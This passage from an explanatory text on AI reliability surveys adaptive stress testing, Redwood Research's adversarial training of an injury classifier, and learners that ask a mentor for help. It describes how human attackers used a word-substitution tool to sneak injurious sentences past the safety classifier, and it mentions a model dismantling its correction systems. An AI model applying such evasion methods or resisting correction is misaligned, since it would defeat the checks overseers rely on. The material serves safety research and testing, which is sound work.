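The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Those who raise the objection want worst-case guarantees, which they think adversarial training could provide if developers could also inspect the model's internal workings. Others doubt that such guarantees are possible and would put more effort into estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

Defenders of the low-stakes approach agree that it does not cover a model that dismantles the systems used to correct it. They hope that avoiding irreversible harm is much easier than making the best decision every time, because a model can leave a wide safety margin. For example, a robot that must never fall off a platform can stay three metres from the edge and still do nearly all its work. If they are right, avoiding irreversible harm is the only behaviour that training would need to ensure on all inputs.

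This hope is weaker for large tasks in which many harmless-looking decisions combine. Suppose five copies of a model vote, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five share the same flaw and make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to share flaws, so splitting a dangerous task into small decisions does not necessarily keep the harm from each mistake small.

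### Searching in a simulator

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures. For example, a car's braking system might fail only if sensor noise takes the worst of 20 equally likely levels at each of five successive moments. The chance of this is 1 in 20⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million, so engineers would need 3.2 million runs on average to see one failure.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses the result of each run to choose the next. If worse noise at any one moment makes the car stop closer to a pedestrian, a search can try all 20 noise levels for the first moment, keep the worst, and move on to the second, finding the failure within 100 runs. The search can also favour more probable disturbances, so that it doesn't mostly return accidents that are very rare or that no car could avoid.

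The search is this fast only if some runs come closer to a crash than others. If the car stops at the same distance in every run except the fatal one, the search has nothing to guide it and may again need millions of runs. The simulator must also be able to produce the situation that causes the crash.

A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or made of lights, as Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) note in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Drivers should sometimes ignore a stop sign, for example when a traffic officer holds it upside down or when it appears on a shirt. A simulator that contains only ordinary signs at junctions would not test these cases. Hendrycks and colleagues call for benchmarks with new and extreme shifts, including some that are difficult for people, and for simulated events that permanently change what happens next.

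### An experiment with human attackers

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a system that would almost never make one particular kind of mistake. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. A language model continued three-sentence story excerpts with one more sentence, and the researchers treated any sentence that introduced an injury to a character as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, had to recognise and reject such sentences.

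The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story fragments. They then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious fragments that the classifier accepted as safe.
2. Another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased these fragments, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote fragments with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate of injury.

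After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. To make the comparison fair, they removed as many ordinary fragments as they added adversarial ones. They then measured how long a contractor needed to find one failure:

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

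Failures therefore became about twice as hard to find, but one person using the tool could still find 18 in an eight-hour day. Fragments that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the remaining weaknesses predated retraining.

Accuracy on ordinary data did not fall. On about 100,000 new fragments, the original and the final classifier each missed two of the 2,447 injurious ones. Both were strict enough to reject about a quarter of the harmless fragments, but this did not noticeably lower the quality of the stories, because the language model could generate another sentence. Such strictness would not work in a hospital, which cannot discard a quarter of its patients.

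The same result also means the search did not measurably reduce failures on ordinary inputs. With only two misses, a test of this size could not have detected a modest improvement. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in a million cases, testers need about three million consecutive cases without a failure.

Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), later said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. A colleague using the rewriting tool had taken about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

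One reason was that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. Most of the tool-assisted examples held back from training described injuries, but at an ordinary threshold of 50% the classifier labelled more than 99% of these examples harmless. dmz also suspects that much of the measured gain came from recognising the style of the attacks. The contractors often repeated a few simple tactics and wrote borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded any injury that got past the classifier. A classifier can learn to flag such texts without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere.

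A reader of the follow-up found that GPT-3 recognised the injury in the exploding-eyes example when he asked it to go through the text step by step. This does not show that GPT-3 was more robust, because the example came from a search that targeted a different model. A fair comparison would need a new search against GPT-3.

The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and dmz attributes some of the failures to poor choices in training. The project is therefore weak evidence about what adversarial training could achieve with a better model. He suggested rewarding attackers for finding the most serious failures, and retraining after each of many small batches so that attackers would have to keep inventing new tactics.

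### Cases outside the stated set

A model may pass every test in its stated set and still fail on a case nobody thought to include. Much research on adversarial training allows only very small changes to each pixel, as in the 10,000-pixel example. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that real attackers have no reason to respect this limit. Someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate an image, and malware only has to evade the detector, even if it doesn't resemble any harmless program.

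A larger set covers more cases but makes training harder. It may also lower average accuracy, as happened when the hospital prepared for a ward full of children. No set can include events that nobody has imagined. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual prices and to the effects of their own trades, and about a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within minutes. Testing each trading program separately might not have revealed this danger, because it came partly from feedback between the programs.

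Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers should stress-test models on extreme events and that models should also adapt, since nobody can anticipate everything during training. They add that adaptive models would need protection against poisoned data.

### Combining a search with data from use

The simplest way to combine adaptation with a search for extreme cases is to train on the failures the search finds. In Redwood's experiment, adversarial fragments made up about 11% of the final training data, far more than their share in ordinary stories. Such overrepresentation can skew a model's predictions, much as a change in class frequencies does. It apparently did not here, since the classifier rejected 25.5% of harmless fragments before the adversarial ones were added and 24.5% after.

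If the model later adapts during use, it may forget what it learned from the search, because ordinary data contain almost none of the rare cases. The operator should therefore keep a list of the failures found and test every new version on them. The operator also needs to search again from time to time, because an update can create new weaknesses.

Testers can in turn use data from use of the model to decide where to look. If most disagreements between the hospital's adapted and released versions involve one new scanner, testers can search for extreme cases among that scanner's images. This focuses testing on conditions that patients meet, but it does not uncover dangers unrelated to anything in the data.

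### Asking for help on unfamiliar inputs

A model can also hand an unusual case to a person instead of guessing. This can work the first time the case appears, even if nobody imagined it beforehand. If the system with 10,000 daily decisions refers the most unusual 0.1% of its inputs to a supervisor, the supervisor has ten to review each day. If the one-in-a-million input is among those referred, the supervisor sees it before it causes any harm.

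The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues analyses when this can work. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The learner never observes the risk it has taken. It relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*: copying the mentor's action from a similar input adds at most

L × distance between the two inputs

to the risk of catastrophe, where L is a constant.

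For example, a program that sets drug doses by body weight might have seen the mentor's dose for a 70 kg patient. If L is 0.0001 per kilogram, giving the same dose to a 72 kg patient adds a risk of at most 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. For a 110 kg patient, the added risk could be as high as 0.004, or 1 in 250, so the program should ask the mentor.

Local generalisation alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any learner that asks a mentor about a vanishing share of its inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the learner can't use an answer in one section to work out the correct action in another.

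With 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the learner has no information about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of these. If the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and L is 1, a wrong guess has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. But over a million decisions the learner guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

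Better results are possible if the mentor follows a policy that an ordinary learner could learn if there were no catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps a collection of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor questions at random to update these weights, which reduces the number of mistakes. Before it acts, it also finds the nearest input on which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks for help if that input is too far away. This check limits the harm from each mistake. As the number of decisions grows, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions that need a question approach zero.

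They approach it slowly if an input consists of many numbers. For T decisions and inputs with n dimensions, the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million decisions require about 100,000 questions when inputs have one dimension and about 720,000 when they have ten. The factor in the extra risk rises from 0.01 to 0.52. A photograph has thousands of dimensions. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice only if a few features capture what makes two inputs similar and the mentor is nearly always safe.

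The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to learners that must also earn rewards when their actions have lasting effects. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently. If the learner enters Hell, its shortfall therefore includes every reward the mentor goes on to earn elsewhere. Under similar assumptions, the average shortfall and the share of questions still approach zero. This guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

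In practice, recognising that an input is unfamiliar is the hard part. Researchers tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always next to the right-hand wall, so training did not establish whether the goal was to reach the coin or the wall. When the coin was somewhere else, the screen still looked ordinary, and sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did not help. A simple rule that triggered a request for help after a long time on an unfinished level worked better. This suits a game, but the request would come too late where the first wrong move is irreversible.

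A model without a mentor may still be able to stop. In tests, researchers told language-model agents to quit whenever they could not rule out harmful consequences. The agents' average safety score rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Stopping is safe only where doing nothing is safe, as it is for an agent about to delete files but not for a car in the fast lane.
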